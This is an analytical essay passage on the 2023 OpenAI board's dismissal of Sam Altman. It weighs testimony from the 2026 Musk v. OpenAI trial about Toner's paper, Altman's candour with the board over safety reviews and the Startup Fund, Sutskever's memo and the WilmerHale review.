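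OpenAI's lawyer raised Toner's links to Anthropic's founders through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, suggesting something worse than poor judgment on Toner's part. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy, and his answers about the links added little.

According to Sutskever, on a call the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Both Amodeis joined a later call. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

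This is the strongest evidence for the conflict-of-interest argument, but it is fairly weak. It suggests that Toner trusted Anthropic to run OpenAI, which a reader of the paper might have guessed, but it doesn't show that she wrote the paper to help Anthropic. The merger idea also came up just after the board had dismissed its chief executive, when OpenAI was in danger of losing its staff. According to Sutskever, none of the other directors who had voted for the dismissal opposed the merger.

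Some people at OpenAI worried more about effective altruism than about Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the dismissal, executives were discussing the company's association with the movement on a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence". Toner was an obvious target of that concern because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. If executives wanted her out because of this, the paper was more a convenient reason than the main one.

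The case for Toner starts from the directors' duty to the nonprofit's mission. A director can reasonably think that a paper on AI companies' promises serves that mission if she believes that competition between the companies is dangerous and that governments should know how to judge those promises. Toner also wrote the paper as part of her job at Georgetown's CSET, which researches AI policy. OpenAI had praised her knowledge of AI policy when it appointed her, so it had reason to expect that she would keep publishing on it.

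Hours after Altman's dismissal, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they were endangering the company and violating their responsibilities. Toner answered that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with the mission. The Times reported this exchange, and Sutskever remembered her answer as even blunter. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time the answer was "definitely" no. Toner and Sutskever both put the mission before the company but disagreed about how much the mission needed it.

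The same disagreement applies to the paper on a smaller scale. OpenAI was the nonprofit's main means of pursuing its mission, so a director had to care about anything that might harm it, including trouble with regulators. But the likely harm was small. Axios (2023) interviewed CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, after the press had tied the paper to the dismissal, and observed that university research centres don't often get involved in Silicon Valley boardroom fights. The attempt to remove Toner drew far more attention to a few paragraphs about ChatGPT than CSET would probably have drawn by itself.

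Toner was entitled to publish the paper, and a reprimand was about as much as it deserved. But she should have shown the other directors the passages on OpenAI before publication. The board could then have discussed Altman's objections with everyone present, without giving him a veto over her research.

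## Whether directors could trust what Altman told them

If Altman misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner, the directors had reason to take it seriously, because some of them already doubted what he told them about the company. Their complaints went back to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Toner said in her May 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's live blog of the trial, reported that she had come across screenshots on Twitter. Learning of the launch this way didn't surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but it persuaded her that Altman was not motivated to help the board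 oversee the company.

Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew what the company was about to release, so the complaint is that nobody told the directors who worked elsewhere.

Altman doesn't seem to have disputed this. Answering for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a decent explanation, since few people at OpenAI in November 2022 expected the chatbot to matter much. Taken alone, the episode shows carelessness about the board, and nobody claims that Altman said anything false about the release.

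According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would not receive its profits. Toner complained in 2024 that he had kept his ownership from the board while presenting himself as an independent director.

According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman testified under oath that he had been the fund's general partner, the party that controls it, only temporarily. He said that every other executive had equity in OpenAI and that putting one of them in charge would have caused tax problems. He also said he had never received any money from the fund.

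This explains why the fund was in his name, but not why the directors didn't know. Directors with financial stakes could not vote on some decisions, so the board needed to know who owned what, even if the owner made nothing from it. A tax arrangement is also easy to disclose. Musk's lawyer raised a similar objection to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman had said he had no equity in OpenAI, and the lawyer objected that he had not mentioned an indirect interest he held through another company.

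### The Deployment Safety Board

The other three episodes concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal body that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release.

In December 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the DSB had approved only one. The unapproved features reportedly included one that let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and another that turned it into a personal assistant. This account comes from Hagey and later reporting. Toner supported it in general terms in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes more than once. Altman seems not to have given a specific reply.

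Altman may have been mistaken about which reviews had finished. But he made a false statement to the board about safety, and Toner discovered it only because she asked for documents. A director who has caught one such error has to check everything else, which is hard from outside the company with almost no staff.

As McCauley was leaving the same meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the model there without waiting for the DSB, and Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefing. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified at the trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the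 microscope* describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

Campbell was not a director, so her testimony is evidence of what Microsoft did, not of what Altman told the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey, writes that Altman "allowed" the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* accuses him only of failing to report it. The weaker claim is safer, but it still assumes he knew about the breach when he briefed the directors, which is likely if ordinary employees were already talking about it.

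The best-documented episode involved Murati rather than the board. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the DSB. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that when a lawyer asked her in her deposition whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model through the DSB.

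A Slack message from the time supports her. When she asked Kwon about it, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later said the matter was "not a big deal".

Altman's statement was wrong, and Murati swore that it was a lie. Kwon's message makes an honest mistake a little more plausible, since people do get false impressions from conversations with lawyers. No unreviewed model reached the public, but that was because Murati distrusted Altman enough to check.

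### From Sutskever's approach to the vote

Bloomberg reported soon after the dismissal that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023. This gave him a personal grievance against Altman, though he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

The independent directors became involved when Sutskever contacted Toner. She testified that this conversation was the starting point for Altman's dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In her 2024 interview, she said that two executives, apparently Sutskever and Murati, had complained to the board about Altman in October.

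Brockman reported to Murati, but according to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, he went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised problems with Altman, he started bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and stopped only after she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, it is worse than most of the other episodes, because it suggests he was trying to control what directors heard from his staff.

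D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner then discussed Altman among themselves and with Sutskever for several weeks. On a date Sutskever couldn't remember, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. He compiled the memo in response and, because he worried that it would leak, sent it to the three of them in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear".

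According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors voted on 16 November and told Altman the next day. If Toner has the month right, less than seven weeks passed between the first complaint and the vote, and Altman spent part of that time lobbying some of the same directors to remove her.

### The Sutskever memo

In the memo, Sutskever accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he had told the independent directors this before he wrote it down, and that he thought the right response was "termination". He said he had been "pretty careful" in writing the memo, but most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it, he conceded that he had checked very little. The table lists some of the charges discussed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition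 Transcript*.

| Charge | Sutskever's source | What he said under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion about the DSB | Murati | He never spoke to Kwon, and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB |
| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | He didn't check with Lightcap |
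| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | It didn't occur to him to ask Brockman |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Murati was his source |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired | Not stated | He didn't know the exact conditions, but thought Altman should have refused outright |
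| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Asked what the lying in this episode was, he pointed to these conflicting statements |

These charges vary a lot in strength. Sutskever knew firsthand about the conflicting promises to him and Pachocki. The complaint about Dario Amodei describes a manager avoiding a hard decision, which isn't dishonest. The claim about Y Combinator had passed through two people before it reached Sutskever, and Paul Graham, the co-founder who had made Altman its president, has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

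The memo named people the directors could talk to, including the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had talked to them, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing them. He said he had "fully believed" Murati. He had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

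He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. That criticism applies to him too, as he had been a director since at least 2017. But he told the lawyer he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. Murati later confirmed under oath the main point about the DSB. The directors could have got the same confirmation in 2023 with one phone call to Kwon. They didn't call because they feared Altman would find out, but that left them with accusations they couldn't easily defend in public.

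Accounts differ on the memo's length because Sutskever wrote two. The one about Altman is 52 pages long, and he also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. Reporters who later reviewed the memos described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, a figure that probably covers both memos. Lawyers questioning Sutskever in October 2025 had only the 52-page memo, and Musk's side complained that it had not received the other.

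### What the witnesses said in May 2026

Toner told the court that the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Field and Lopatto (2026), on The Verge's live blog, summarised the dismissal as "primarily" about the Startup Fund, but Toner's own words are better evidence of her reasons.

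Her cross-examination about the board's process revealed that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

Jurors watched McCauley's deposition on 7 May. She said that people at OpenAI had copied Altman's "pattern of lying", which produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". The headline of Law360's report, Atkins's *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (2026), quotes a stronger phrase. McCauley and Toner had used "toxic culture of lying" in The Economist two years earlier, attributing it to senior leaders who had spoken privately to the board. McCauley was therefore partly repeating what executives had told her, and her only role at OpenAI was as a director.

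Murati, the main source for the case against Altman, saw him at work every day and stood by what she had reported. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that, when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". She said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". But she described her criticism as "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She also said that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

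Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo said that this was not his question and asked whether Altman had misled people in business. "I do not think so," Altman said, according to DW. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also complained that when the directors fired him, they said he had not been consistently candid and refused to say why.

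That last complaint is fair, because he couldn't answer charges he hadn't heard. His denial that he meant to deceive anyone is a reasonable answer to an accusation of lying, and none of the episodes proves beyond doubt that he did. But directors need accurate information, and a chief executive who is honestly wrong about which safety reviews have taken place is not much more useful to them than one who lies.

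### The WilmerHale review and the reply in The Economist

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In its summary of the findings, published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the previous board. Each side could cite parts of the summary in its favor.

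WilmerHale's main finding in Altman's favour was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. But it also found that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

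The summary says that Altman's conduct didn't require his dismissal, but it doesn't say that he had been honest or whether any of the individual accusations were true. It also says that the decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety. The three complaints about the DSB may be consistent with this, because they can be read as being about whether Altman described safety reviews accurately. A director could object to inaccurate accounts without thinking GPT-4 was dangerous.

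OpenAI published only a short summary of the review. People involved have since said that WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers orally and didn't write a full report. Some of them thought that the inquiry had concentrated on possible crimes and paid too little attention to Altman's integrity. Taylor called the inquiry thorough and independent and saw no need for a written report. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the summary, which came from a company that had just decided to keep Altman as chief executive.

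Toner and McCauley were unhappy with the outcome of the investigation. They said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and that they had told the investigators this, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

Two months later they argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures. Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept these claims. They cited the WilmerHale findings and said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

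They were no doubt sincere, but this is poor evidence about 2022 and 2023. Altman had just briefly lost his job over a lack of candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the new directors. The only episode they addressed in any detail was the launch of ChatGPT. A better reply would also have dealt with the Startup Fund and the GPT-4 approvals.

### The verdict

The May 2026 verdict didn't settle the question either. The nine advisory jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for bringing his claims. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, KTVU reported.

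Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's obligations to Musk and to its charitable purpose. The jurors could have found for either side whether or not they believed Toner, McCauley and Murati.
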